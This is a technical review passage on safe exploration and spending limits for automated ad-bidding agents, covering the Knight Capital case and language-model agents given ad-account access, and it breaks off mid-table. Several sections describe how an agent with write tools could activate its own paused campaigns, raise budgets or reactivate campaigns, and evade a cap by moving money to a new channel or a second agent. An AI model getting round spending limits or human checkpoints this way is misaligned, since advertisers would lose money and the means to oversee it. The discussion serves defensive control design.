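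A higher bid level affects the total in two ways. Suppose that raising it by one yuan wins at most k extra impressions in that step, each worth at most v_max. The immediate reward then rises by at most k·v_max. The extra impressions also cost money, at most p_max each, so up to k·p_max yuan less remains for later. If one yuan more or less in the account changes the later reward by at most m, the later reward changes by at most m·k·p_max. Adding the two effects, with the discount factor γ on later rewards, gives the largest possible change per yuan:

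L = k · (v_max + γ · m · p_max)

The agent may now choose any bid level within ξ of the trusted one for ΔT consecutive steps, starting at step t₁. In all other steps, it follows the trusted policy.

To find the total loss, imagine a series of days. On the first, the agent follows the trusted policy throughout. On the second it explores in one step, on the third in two, and so on until it explores in all ΔT steps. Each day adds one exploratory bid to the day before, and after that bid both days continue with the trusted policy. The Q function of the trusted policy measures exactly this kind of difference. If aₜ is the exploratory bid level and aₜ* the trusted one, the differences add up to:

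V(exploring) − V(trusted) = Σ γᵗ · E[Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ*)]

The sum covers the ΔT exploratory steps. Each bracket is at most L·ξ in size, because the two bid levels are at most ξ apart, and no factor γᵗ is larger than the first one. The loss is therefore at most:

ξ · γ^t₁ · L · ΔT

To respect the floor, the designer chooses ξ so that this product is no more than ε.

Suppose the trusted policy in the worked campaign bids 40 yuan per expected conversion. It pays 20 on average because it pays its rivals' prices, not its own bids. The fast agent bids twice as much, and one fast step in an otherwise steady day costs one conversion. That is a loss of 1/40 = 0.025 conversions per yuan of bid level. With L = 0.025, ε = 2.4 and no discounting, the permitted intervals are:

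| Exploratory steps | Largest ξ | Permitted bid levels |
|---|---|---|
| 96 (all day) | 1 yuan | 39 to 41 yuan |
| 24 (six hours) | 4 yuan | 36 to 44 yuan |
| 8 (two hours) | 12 yuan | 28 to 52 yuan |

An agent that explores all day can change its bids only slightly. If it explores for two hours, it can try quite different bids, but it learns little about the effects of bidding that way all day.

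Mou and colleagues also conclude that exploring later in the day is safer. With γ = 0.99, the bound for exploration that starts at noon is 38% lower than for the same exploration starting at midnight. The difference comes only from discounting, though, and an advertiser loses as much from a missed sale in the afternoon as from one earlier in the day.

### Which bids to try

Within the interval, the simplest choice is random noise around the trusted bid. It wastes many trials on bids that probably aren't worth trying. Mou and colleagues instead favour bids that look promising to the policy in training. The probability of choosing bid level a is proportional to:

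exp( −(a − a*)² / (2σ²) + Q̂(a)/τ )

The first term gives more weight to bids closer to the trusted one, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The second gives more weight to bids with a higher predicted total Q̂, and a smaller τ increases the effect of the prediction. For example, with a trusted bid level of 40, σ = 2 and τ = 0.1, the agent is 1.6 times as likely to choose 42 as 40 if Q̂ is 0.1 conversions higher at 42. It is about a fifth as likely to choose 38 as 40 if Q̂ is 0.1 lower at 38. The live system draws 50 bid levels at random from the interval, calculates these weights, and picks one of the 50.

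The prediction may be wrong because the policy is still being trained. The guarantee therefore depends only on the interval, which holds however inaccurate Q̂ is.

Training then alternates with data collection:

1. The trusted policy bids as usual, and its logs serve to train a first new policy offline.
2. The exploring policy collects live data, with its bids centred on the trusted policy and shifted towards what the new policy considers promising.
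3. The engineers train the next policy offline on the collected data and return to the second step.

The offline training uses conservative Q-learning, with an added penalty that keeps the shape of the Q function close to that of an earlier Q function. The penalty makes the resulting policy depend less on the random starting point of training. In live tests of policies trained from ten starting points, nine beat a policy trained in the simulator, and the tenth was 0.5% worse.

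### What the live tests found

In simulation, Mou and colleagues guided exploration with seven Q functions that ranged from bad to good. The worst exploring policy earned 3.52% less than the trusted policy, within the permitted loss of 5%.

An experiment on Taobao tested exploration on 1,300 advertisers. When exploration favored promising bids, conversions fell by 1.83% and spending rose by 0.67%, so each conversion cost about 2.5% more. With plain random noise, conversions fell by 3.32% and spending rose by 1.11%, so each conversion cost about 4.6% more. Both versions stayed inside the interval. The comparison therefore supports favoring promising bids, but it doesn't show how much loss the interval prevented, because no group explored without one.

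For the training rounds, 10,000 advertisers supplied data and 1,500 took part in each later comparison. The table shows the change in conversions.

| Round | Against a simulator-trained policy | Against the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 0, logs of the trusted policy only | +3.20% | – |
| 1 | +3.41% | +0.65% |
| 2 | +3.57% | +0.47% |
| 3 | +3.75% | +0.95% |

Most of the gain came in round 0, before any exploration. Three rounds of live exploration added about half a percentage point, and even that is uncertain. Each side of the comparisons between rounds had only 8,000 to 9,300 conversions, and the two sides differed by 40 to 88. If purchases are independent, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 130. The results are good evidence that training on real logs beats training in this simulator, but much weaker evidence that exploration then improves the policy further.

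### Weak points of the guarantee

The bound depends on L, and Mou and colleagues never measure the constants in it. They argue that the constants must be moderate in a stable market, since otherwise advertisers could win far more impressions by raising their bids slightly. That is plausible on average, but if many impressions have the same minimum price, raising a bid from just below that price to just above it takes an advertiser from winning none of them to winning all of them. The stated assumption doesn't rule out such a jump, because it only limits how many impressions a given bid can win. The derivation also treats the value of money as linear, which is accurate only for small changes.

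They set ξ to 0.5 in the simulation and 0.1 in the live system, without deriving either value from the bound. In the simulation, the trusted policy earned a total value of about 212, so a 5% loss is 10.6. If exploration lasts all 96 steps, a ξ of 0.5 satisfies the bound only if L is at most 10.6/(0.5 × 96) ≈ 0.22. It is unknown whether L was that small. The values of ξ are best seen as settings that worked in the tests.

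Here too, an average can hide bad days and large losses for individual advertisers. An average loss of 1.83% could mean that every advertiser lost a little, or that one in twenty lost more than a third of its conversions and the rest lost nothing. An agent that matched the trusted policy on 19 days out of 20 and sold nothing on the twentieth would exactly meet a floor that allows a 5% loss. A platform can absorb such a day more easily than a shop with one campaign. To protect individual advertisers, the platform would have to measure each one's losses separately, which takes much longer because each has few conversions.

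A poor trusted policy sets a low floor. If the policy in use produces the fast day, the floor is 22.8 conversions and an equally wasteful agent passes. The safe interval then keeps exploration close to 80 yuan, even though the campaign needs bids around 40. The platform could replace the trusted policy whenever a new one passes, but if each replacement can be up to 5% worse than the last, ten replacements can reduce results to about 60% of the original. Mou and colleagues avoid this by centring every round on the same trusted policy, though that also keeps later rounds from exploring around a better one.

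The floor limits only the extra loss from learning, not losses caused by changes in the market. If rivals double their bids, the trusted policy may lose half its conversions, and an agent that copies it will still meet the floor. A target based on last month's results would reveal the decline, but it would also penalize the agent for a loss it may have been unable to avoid.

The interval protects advertisers only while the system collects data. The newly trained policy may bid outside it, so advertisers have no such guarantee during its first live test.

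### When the learner doesn't know the limit

A learner has to try bids whose results it can't yet predict, and some of them will break the advertiser's limits. Castiglioni, Nuara and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Online Bid Optimization with Return-On-Investment and Budget Constraints subject to Uncertainty*, prove that no learner can always avoid this conflict between learning and staying within the limits.

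The agent sets one bid per day for each group of ads. Its goal is to maximize revenue while keeping expected spending within a daily budget and the return on spending above a minimum. The number of clicks a bid will bring and their cost are unknown in advance.

Two measures of how well the agent learns are its regret and the number of days it breaks a limit. Regret is the total revenue it misses compared with an agent that knew the best permitted bids from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of days T, the average daily loss shrinks towards zero. For example, regret of √T is 10 after 100 days and 100 after 10,000, so the daily average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Ideally, the number of days on which the agent breaks a limit also grows more slowly than T.

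Castiglioni and colleagues show that an agent can't guarantee both low regret and few violations. If bidding correctly earns at most 1 a day over T days, no algorithm can keep both regret and the number of violations clearly below T/2 in every possible market.

The proof uses two markets that look almost the same. The agent can bid or stay out. Bidding earns 1, and the budget is 1. In the first market, bidding costs 1 on average, so the agent should bid every day. In the second, it costs slightly more, 1 + δ, so the agent should never bid. The agent must bid on more than half of the days to keep regret low in the first market, but on fewer than half to keep violations low in the second. It therefore has to find out which market it is in. Because daily costs vary by chance, the number of observations this takes grows with 1/δ². For any period T, there is a δ so small that the period is too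 short to tell the markets apart.

Suppose an advertiser has a daily budget of 960 yuan, and a certain bid costs an average of either 960 or 970 yuan a day, with a typical daily variation of 200 yuan. Even with ordinary numbers like these, telling the two averages apart with 95% confidence takes about 4,300 days, or nearly 12 years.

The result covers only the number of violations, not their size, and in the hard case each one is tiny. It also applies only to expected costs, which the agent has to estimate. A hard limit on actual spending is still possible, because a rule that blocks any bid the remaining budget can't cover needs no such estimate. There is no equivalent rule for the return on spending, because nobody can know before bidding whether the clicks will pay off.

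### Three ways to choose between learning and obeying

Castiglioni and colleagues designed three algorithms that handle the conflict differently. All three use past results to estimate the clicks and cost of every possible bid, with a margin of uncertainty around each estimate, and then calculate the best combination of bids.

- **GCB** assumes the best case throughout, with many clicks and low costs. It therefore tries bids that turn out to break the limits. Its regret grows roughly with √T, but it may violate a limit almost every day.
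- **GCBsafe** still assumes many clicks when it compares revenue, but few clicks and high costs when it checks the limits. If no combination passes, it uses bids known to be safe, such as not bidding. The expected number of violations stays below a small constant, but regret can grow in proportion to T, because the best bids often lie right at a limit and never pass the cautious check.
- **GCBsafe with a tolerance** applies the cautious check to slightly looser limits. The best bids can then pass once the uncertainty is small enough, so regret again grows roughly with √T. The original limits may be broken, but with high probability by no more than the tolerance.

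The researchers tested the algorithms on simulated campaigns based on data from an Italian hotel advertising agency. The main test covered ten markets over 57 days, with 100 runs per market. The shares of days in the table are averages over the ten markets.

| Algorithm | Revenue compared with GCB | Days below the required return | Days over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCB | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| GCBsafe | 56% | 2% | 0% |
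| GCBsafe, tolerance 0.05 | 66% | 4.5% | 0% |
| GCBsafe, tolerance 0.10 | 78% | 60% | 0% |

GCBsafe earned 77% of GCB's revenue in one market and only 22% in another. These gaps overstate the revenue lost to caution, because GCB earned part of its revenue by breaking the limits.

A tolerance of 0.05 increased revenue with few additional violations. Doubling the tolerance increased revenue further, but the agent then missed the original return target by a small amount on most days. In a related test with a required return of 10, a tolerance of 0.05 permitted a return of 9.95. An advertiser that chose 10 as a round number would hardly mind that, but one that goes bankrupt below 10 should set a higher required return before allowing a tolerance.

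The theoretical guarantee requires much larger tolerances than the tests used, although small tolerances seem to work in practice. With five groups of ads, a daily budget of 100 and a period of 60 days, the formula gives a minimum return tolerance of 0.66, while the largest value in that test was 0.15.

The 5% tolerance in the performance floor gives the agent room to learn, but advertisers bear the resulting losses. If exploration reduces an advertiser's conversions by 1.83% every day, the loss over a year equals almost seven days of conversions. Platforms can reduce this loss by limiting how long each advertiser takes part.

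### Exploring whole days at a time

Li and colleagues found that small random changes to single bids teach an agent little, partly because the policy's next bid cancels much of each change. Suppose the policy bids too low all day and random noise raises one bid. Spending then exceeds the plan, so the policy lowers the next bid. The agent would need data from a whole day of higher bids, but such a day would almost never occur.

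Their method instead changes the policy's parameters once at the start of the day and keeps them fixed until midnight, so one campaign may bid slightly higher than usual all day and another slightly lower. In simulation, this gave the same average result as independent noise, but it produced some days with far better results than independent noise did.

Whole-day exploration also produced many bad days, and offline training tends to imitate its data, so Li and colleagues give good days more weight. To reduce the influence of luck, they replace each day's actual rewards with a model's predicted rewards for the same bids. They then compare the total with what is normal for that campaign. A day 10% above normal gets 2.7 times the weight of a normal day, and one 10% below gets about a third. In their simulation, training on whole-day exploration improved the starting policy by 7.5% with these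 weights and made it 16% worse without them.

They also replace the fixed interval around the trusted bid. They object that its width is very hard to choose and that it blocks good bids along with bad ones. Their check accepts an exploratory bid as long as:

reward so far + Q(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ (1 − ε) · V(trusted)

Here Q predicts how the rest of the day will go if the agent makes this bid and then returns to the trusted policy. In the worked campaign, this check accepts two fast steps and rejects the third.

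In the simulation, exploration under this check improved on the original policy by 10.9%, compared with 3.3% under a fixed interval and 15.2% with no safety rule. The comparison depends on the width of the fixed interval, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1 and Mou and colleagues set at 0.5 in a similar simulation.

Li and colleagues present a proof that their check keeps average results above the floor for any exploring policy. The proof fails when chance affects the results. Suppose chance events in the morning make it equally likely that the trusted policy would end the day with 60 conversions or with 36. Its average is still 48 and the floor is 45.6. On a lucky day, the check allows bad exploratory bids until the expected total has fallen to 45.6. On an unlucky day, the trusted policy takes over and gets 36. The average is then 40.8, which is 15% below the trusted policy's average instead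 of the permitted 5%.

The proof wrongly assumes average luck after the last exploratory bid of a day, when a bid is more likely to be the last one if bad luck follows. The sum behind the earlier bound suggests that the system could instead add up the conversions each exploratory bid is expected to lose compared with the trusted bid in the same situation, and stop exploring before the day's total exceeds 2.4. Good luck would then no longer allow extra exploration, and the average loss would stay within 5% if the predictions were right.

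The flaw did not appear in the simulated tests. With permitted losses of 40%, 30% and 20%, the actual losses were 20.2%, 13.7% and 3.9%. With a permitted loss of 10% or less, the exploring policy did slightly better than the trusted one.

On Alibaba's platform, 20,000 campaigns collected data for one day in each round, and 1,500 campaigns then tested the new policy for ten days. After the first round, the new policy produced 1.8% more conversions than a fixed policy trained offline, and after the fourth it produced 3.6% more. The improvement from round to round was clearer than in the earlier experiment. But these figures describe the trained policies, and Li and colleagues don't report how the live exploration affected the results of the campaigns that supplied the data.

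### Live learning in 2026

Some agents now learn continuously from their own live results, but under tight restrictions. The *HOBA* agent of Wu and colleagues chooses among ready-made bidding policies and can't set bids directly. Its reward includes small penalties for switching between policies and for departing from the planned rate of spending. If the language model that sets the permitted range keeps producing invalid settings, the system returns to the last valid ones. In a large live test at Kuaishou, the agent raised what the company calls target cost by 3.6%. Target cost is probably the value of the conversions at the prices advertisers had agreed to pay.

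This design limits what the agent can choose but doesn't limit how much it can lose over a day. Good policies don't always combine well. Suppose one policy spends most of the budget before noon and another spends most of it afterwards. An agent that follows the second in the morning and the first in the afternoon may leave much of the budget unspent. The penalties make this less likely, but only a required minimum for the day's result would address it directly.

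Many developers still avoid live exploration. Cui and colleagues call it prohibitively risky and describe offline learning as the dominant approach. A few years earlier, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues at Meta wrote in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023) that even a slightly worse policy can cost a large company millions of dollars within hours. They therefore advise against running an under-trained agent on even a small share of traffic. They add that the method of Mou and colleagues needs a neural network in the live system and many calculations for each decision.

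Their alternative keeps the existing bidding policy and adjusts only its settings. In a simple controller, for example, two numbers may determine how strongly the policy reacts to current and past deviations from the spending plan. Engineers use neural networks to help find better values during offline training, then discard the networks. The policy still works the same way as before, which makes it easier to explain and repair. But it can't learn behaviour that the old formula doesn't allow, and badly chosen settings could still make its bids swing up and down.

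The training data for this method come from the live system, which runs the usual policy with a small amount of random noise added to its bids. Korenkevych and colleagues therefore also explore with advertisers' money, but only with bids very close to those of a policy they already trust.

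## Limits enforced outside the agent

A check inside a bidding agent can share the agent's errors. For example, a check that counts predicted conversions misses overbidding caused by errors in those predictions. The rule that forbids actions the agent can't afford doesn't use predictions, but it also fails if a software update switches it off or the agent's program miscounts the money spent.

Designers can enforce a spending limit in a separate program that every order must pass through. The program keeps its own record of spending and rejects any order that would break the limit. This works only if the agent has no other route to the market and can't change the limit. The agent should still be able to read the limit, because it plans badly when it can't see how much of its budget is left.

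### Four controls on the worked campaign

An outer limit can apply to a single order, to spending over a short window, or to total spending. A stop switch halts all orders, automatically or when a person uses it. Suppose a normal bid in the worked campaign is 0.40 yuan per impression, and the fast agent bids 0.80. The table shows one possible setting for each control.

| Control | Setting | Fast day | Slow day |
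|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one bid | 5 yuan | No effect | No effect |
| Cap on one hour | 80 yuan | Budget gone at 11:30 a.m., 24 conversions | No effect |
| Cap on the total | 960 yuan | Budget gone at 6 a.m., 24 conversions | No effect |
| Stop switch | Trips at 240 yuan if the CPA is above 30 | Bidding stops at 1:30 a.m., 6 conversions, 720 yuan left | No effect |

The cap on one bid would catch a misplaced decimal point that turns 0.40 into 40, but not the fast agent's bids, which are only twice the normal size. The hourly cap makes the money last longer but doesn't lower the cost per conversion, and neither does a fixed cap that shuts the agent out for part of each step. The cap on the total limits the loss to 960 yuan but doesn't keep the budget from running out early.

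The stop switch saves the most money, but someone has to take over afterwards. If a person restarts the campaign at 8 a.m. with the right bid level, the remaining 720 yuan can buy about 36 more conversions, or 42 in total. If nobody does, the campaign ends the day with 6 conversions, fewer than on the slow day.

The four controls can only block orders, so none of them helps on the slow day. The advertiser therefore also needs an alarm for low spending.

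### Knight Capital

Share trading provides a well-documented case of missing outer limits. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a software error. The software followed fixed rules rather than learning, and the error came from a badly installed update, but the case is still relevant to learning agents because an outer limit has to stop bad orders whatever produces them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

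Knight's order router split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent those to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

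On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the signal started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but didn't pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

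The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have caught very little. Knight had a price cap that kept orders within 9.5% of the best current quote, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. Even if it had applied, it would have limited the price of each trade but not the number of trades.

The account where the unwanted positions built up also had a $2 million limit on the total, but Knight had not connected it to the router, so the router kept sending orders. At the average rate, the positions passed $2 million in less than a second, and by the end they came to more than 3,000 times that amount. If the limit had blocked further orders and the loss had shrunk in proportion, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The actual loss would have been somewhat higher because some orders would already have been on their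 way.

Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. Its monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, sent no automatic alerts, and didn't display the limits, so viewers had to memorize them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position growing when the market opened, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

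Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system either. Staff looked for the error while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers as well. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of faulty trading, so even a crude stop switch used after five minutes would have prevented most of it.

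The SEC also pointed to a simpler missing check, a comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it. Detecting that 212 orders went in and millions came out requires no knowledge of prices or strategy. A similar check for a bidding agent would compare the platform's charges with the planned spending.

### The market access rule

US law already required limits of this kind. The SEC had adopted rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, whether for customers or with their own money. As the SEC set out the rule in the 2013 order, a broker needs controls reasonably designed to prevent two kinds of order:

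- orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits in the aggregate, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole
- erroneous orders that exceed limits on price or size, either one by one or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates

The SEC's market access rule sets limits on single orders, orders within a short window, and totals. The requirements for these limits don't mention a stop switch, but the SEC criticised Knight Capital for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

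Brokers must also review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. In its first review, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring tool couldn't block an order. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

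### What an advertising budget covers

The budget settings on an advertising platform often apply to one campaign rather than to everything a person or program may spend. On the social platform X, for example, the advertiser sets a daily and an overall budget for each campaign, but these settings don't limit total spending across new campaigns. X also offers a shared budget for a group of campaigns, which X's *Campaign setup* lists as Spend Caps.

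A story from September 2026 shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of limit. A nine-year-old reportedly spent $118,000 on YouTube ads for his gaming channel with his father's company credit card. AdExchanger's *HBO MAX’s Reddit Account Was Compromised And Used For Ad Fraud* mentions the story in passing and says the father had set a $20 limit.

The father's own account, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated father says his 9-year-old son spent $118,000 on YouTube ad campaigns*, was different. He had set up one promotion with a budget of about $20, and the card was still saved in his Google account. His son then created new campaigns over about three weeks, and the $20 budget didn't apply to them. Even a strict $20 limit on every campaign would have allowed the same total, spread over 5,900 campaigns. In VGC's *‘I’m definitely cooked’*, the father says he should have set up limits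 or used a separate card. A card with a low limit would have capped the total for any number of campaigns.

A 9-year-old's reported $118,000 spending on YouTube ads may not have happened. Protos' *Mighty Mike and the scam-coded future* reports that the child's father showed no proof in his videos and began selling expensive merchandise to raise money. Tom's Hardware's *Father loses job over 9-year-old spending $118,000 on Minecraft YouTube ads* reports that he shared a screenshot, which later disappeared, of a card bill for $118,479.83. The story is therefore weak evidence of a real loss, but the difference it describes between a campaign budget and a limit on total spending is real.

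Anyone who can raise an account-level cap can get around it. AdExchanger reports that hackers took over HBO Max's advertising account on Reddit and ran 108 versions of a fraudulent ad for two days before anyone noticed. Since August 2026, Google has required a one-week wait before new passkeys, which replace passwords, can unlock advertising budgets. The delay gives the owner time to notice an intruder. A similar delay would be useful for an agent's login, but it is safer to give the agent no permission to change the cap.

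### When the platform pays for overspending

Some platforms bear part of the loss themselves. Kuaishou compensates advertisers whose conversions cost more than the agreed price, which gives the platform a reason to prevent overbidding. Li and colleagues build this into the training of *OneBid*. They multiply the number of conversions by the agreed price to get a target cost, and score the agent's spending as follows:

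score = cost, if cost ≤ target cost

score = 2 × target cost − cost, if cost > target cost

With an agreed price of 20 yuan, the three days of the worked campaign score as follows:

| Day | Cost | Conversions | Target cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 960 yuan | 48 | 960 yuan | 960 |
| Fast | 960 yuan | 24 | 480 yuan | 0 |
| Slow | 192 yuan | 16 | 320 yuan | 192 |

A platform that only refunded the excess would still keep 480 yuan on the fast day. The score is harsher because it falls by one yuan for every yuan above the target cost, so an agent trained on it has a strong incentive to avoid the fast day.

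But this kind of compensation protects the advertiser from a high price per conversion, not from a high total bill. If the agent wins 480 conversions at 20 yuan each, the advertiser owes 9,600 yuan and receives no compensation. That could ruin a small shop that can fill only 48 orders a day, yet the agent gets ten times the steady day's score. Such a shop still needs a budget. Pinterest doesn't charge for ads beyond the daily budget, which limits the total bill but not the price per conversion.

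The score also doesn't reward the agent for buying conversions at a lower price. If it buys 48 conversions for 720 yuan, it scores 720, while the same conversions for 960 yuan score 960, so training favours paying up to the agreed price. The time of day when the agent buys conversions doesn't affect the score.

### AI agents with access to ad accounts

During 2026, several platforms began to let language-model agents manage campaigns. The agents create campaigns, choose budgets and adjust settings, and the platform's own bidding software usually sets the individual bids. The agents connect to the platforms through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models operate other software.

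X opened its system to such agents on 24 August 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* that ten of the 23 tools can change a live account. Meta had already allowed this in April, and in May TikTok announced that agents could plan, launch and optimise campaigns without manual intervention, according to Digiday's *TikTok launches MCP server to let AI agents run campaigns*. Google and Amazon started with read-only access, but other companies already sell connectors that can make changes in Google Ads, as Search Engine Journal's *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads* reported in September.

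X's main safeguard is that every campaign an agent creates starts paused and spends nothing until someone or something activates it. Rijo describes this as a human checkpoint. But activating a campaign is one of the ten tools in the list X published at launch, so an agent with write permission can create a campaign and then activate it, unless the software that runs the agent asks a person first. The advertiser can withhold write permission, but X offers no separate permission for creating campaigns without activating them.

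Meta creates new campaigns in a paused state. According to Meta's *Ad creation and management* (2026), the AI client, the program through which the advertiser uses the agent, asks for confirmation before activation. This check is outside the language model, but it depends on software that Meta may not control.

Starting new campaigns in a paused state doesn't restrict changes to campaigns already running. Both platforms give agents tools for editing running campaigns, and X advertises budget changes as one use. If an agent raises a running campaign's daily budget from $10 to $1,000, no activation step follows.

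Neither X nor Meta lists a cap on an agent's total spending among these tools. By late October, X had expanded its set to 74 tools, with instructions for setting a budget on each line item (a group of ads within a campaign), but the instructions still described no cap for the agent as a whole. X suggests testing with a campaign that has a daily budget of $10. An agent that mistakenly created and activated a hundred copies of it would commit $1,000 a day without exceeding any single budget. A Spend Cap could prevent this only if it also covered campaigns the agent creates later.

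The safe way for an advertiser to stop such an agent is to withdraw its access to the account and then pause the campaigns. Active campaigns keep spending after the agent loses access, and if the advertiser pauses them first, the agent can activate them again with its own tools.

Advertising agencies have begun to record what their agents do. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* describes an agency that uses a log to see when agents drift outside preset parameters and reconstruct their decisions. A log that can't block an order has the same weakness as Knight's monitoring tool, although people have more time to react to an advertising campaign than Knight's staff had. *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* (Brinsa, 2026) advises clients whose agencies promise human approval of every step to check whether the software enforces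 it.

Even under a firm cap on total spending, an agent may commit too much to an untested idea. Popov's *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?* gives the example of an agent with $200,000 that moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of advertising channels. If the first useful sales figures take 48 hours to arrive, the agent will have committed $48,000 before anyone can judge the change.

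Popov proposes a separate risk budget, such as $12,000, for unproven changes. An agent spending $1,000 an hour would have to pause after 12 hours. It could instead run the test at $250 an hour for the full two days, though a smaller test gives less certain results. Popov adds that the agent must not be able to raise the cap, earn reward for reaching it, or restart the count by moving the money to a new channel or a second agent.

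### Several agents on one account

If an advertiser has 960 yuan and gives two agents on the same account a limit of 960 each, the agents can spend 1,920 yuan together without either exceeding its limit. The same can happen if one agent hands part of its work to another that starts with a fresh limit. Preventing this requires a limit on the combined spending of all agents. For the same reason, the market access rule requires a limit for the broker as a whole as well as one for each customer.

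A program that enforces a shared limit must also handle simultaneous requests. If 100 yuan remain and both agents request 80, a program that only reads the balance will approve both, and total spending will exceed the limit by 60 yuan. The program has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single operation. The first request then leaves 20 yuan, and the program rejects the second.

A shared limit alone lets one overspending agent use up the others' money. Suppose two campaigns like the one in the worked example share a budget of 1,920 yuan. The fast agent spends 40 yuan per step and the steady agent spends 10, so the money runs out at about 9:36 a.m. By then the steady agent has only 19 conversions, and the two have about 58 together. With a separate limit of 960 yuan each, the fast agent would run out at 6 a.m. with 24 conversions, but the steady agent would still reach its usual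 48, for a total of 72.

However, separate limits can leave money unspent, as they can when several servers split a budget. The advertiser could move the unspent money by hand, or let a program outside both agents do it, as long as the two limits never total more than 1,920 yuan.

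## Language-model agents with budgets

A limit outside the agents can stop them from overspending, but it can't make them finish their work within the budget. Language-model agents face this problem outside advertising too. Such an agent works in turns. The model writes text that may contain a command, other software carries out the command, and the model reads the result before writing again. Each turn costs money, for example for tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), calls to outside tools, or purchases the agent makes directly.

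### What carries over from bidding

Like a bidding agent, a language-model agent makes many small decisions that draw on one budget, and when the budget runs out, often no single decision is the cause. Suppose an agent has 20 steps to arrange a trip and uses 12 of them to compare hotels. Each search is reasonable and would pass a check on its own, but the flights, the payment and the calendar entry need 10 more steps and only 8 are left.

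The hard limit carries over well to language-model agents. Software can count steps and tokens as the agent uses them, so the limit doesn't need a reserve for late charges. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that chooses from a marketplace of tools, where each call has a price and each task has a hard budget in money. The agent writes its own instructions for every call, so the number of possible actions is unlimited and a shield can't list the permitted ones in advance. The shield can still compare the price of a call with the money left.

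Even on the fast day of the worked campaign, though, the advertiser got 24 conversions, whereas an agent that runs out of steps just before it books the trip has achieved nothing. A cut-off at the limit is easy to build, but it can waste everything the agent has spent on the task.

Moving limits on each step fit language-model agents less well. A bidding day has 96 steps whatever the agent does, so a designer can divide the remaining budget by the remaining steps. But a language-model agent usually decides when it has finished, so the designer doesn't know how many steps remain. If the agent has 20,000 tokens and at most 20 turns, an even split would limit it to 1,000 tokens per turn. This would prevent it from writing a 5,000-token plan in the first turn, even if the plan let it finish in six turns.

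Users also set very different budgets and state them in words. The same policy has to adjust its behavior to both "you have 10 steps" and "you have 32 steps".

### Training an agent to use a stated budget

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Tom Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford, is the most direct test of whether an agent can learn this. Lamb and colleagues trained two small language models, versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which the agent carries out a person's requests by writing short programs. The others came from BabyAI, a simple grid world described in text.

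The budget limited steps, tokens or tool calls in AppWorld, and turns in BabyAI. Each policy learned to manage one of these resources, with a budget drawn at random from a fixed set for each training run. The agent's input included the total and remaining budget at every turn.

Lamb and colleagues measured success within budget, which is the share of tasks the agent solves before the budget runs out. They also measured compliance, which is the share of runs that end within the budget when nothing cuts them off, whether or not the agent solves the task.

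Telling the models their budget did not reliably keep them within it. Before this training, the 9B model solved only 37% of the AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the 4B model solved 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the 9B model stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs. Ordinary training, which rewarded success regardless of how much the models spent, made both models better at the tasks, but they spent about the same whatever budget they were given.

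### What each reward pays

The researchers compared ten ways to include the budget in the reward. Let R be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it fails, and let c be its spending divided by its budget. The main designs are:

- **Cut-off:** the run ends at the budget, and the agent receives R for what it has achieved by then.
- **Zero for overspending:** the run may continue, but the agent receives 0 if it ends over budget.
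- **−1 for overspending:** the same, but with −1 instead of 0.
- **Smooth penalty:** the agent receives R minus a penalty that starts at zero when c = 1 and approaches 1 as the overrun grows. The formula is 2σ(2(c − 1)) − 1, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
- **Size penalty:** the agent receives R − 0.5 · (c − 1) if it overspends, and the deduction stops growing at 0.5.
- **Learned price:** every overspending run loses the same amount, up to 1. This amount is a Lagrange multiplier that rises when runs with that budget overspend too often.
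- **Learned price plus size penalty:** both deductions apply, each up to 0.5.

Suppose the budget is 20 steps. The table shows the return for runs of 16 steps and runs of 24 steps, which is 20% over budget. For the two designs with a learned price, the table uses each design's highest price.

| Reward design | Success, 16 steps | Failure, 16 steps | Success, 24 steps | Failure, 24 steps |
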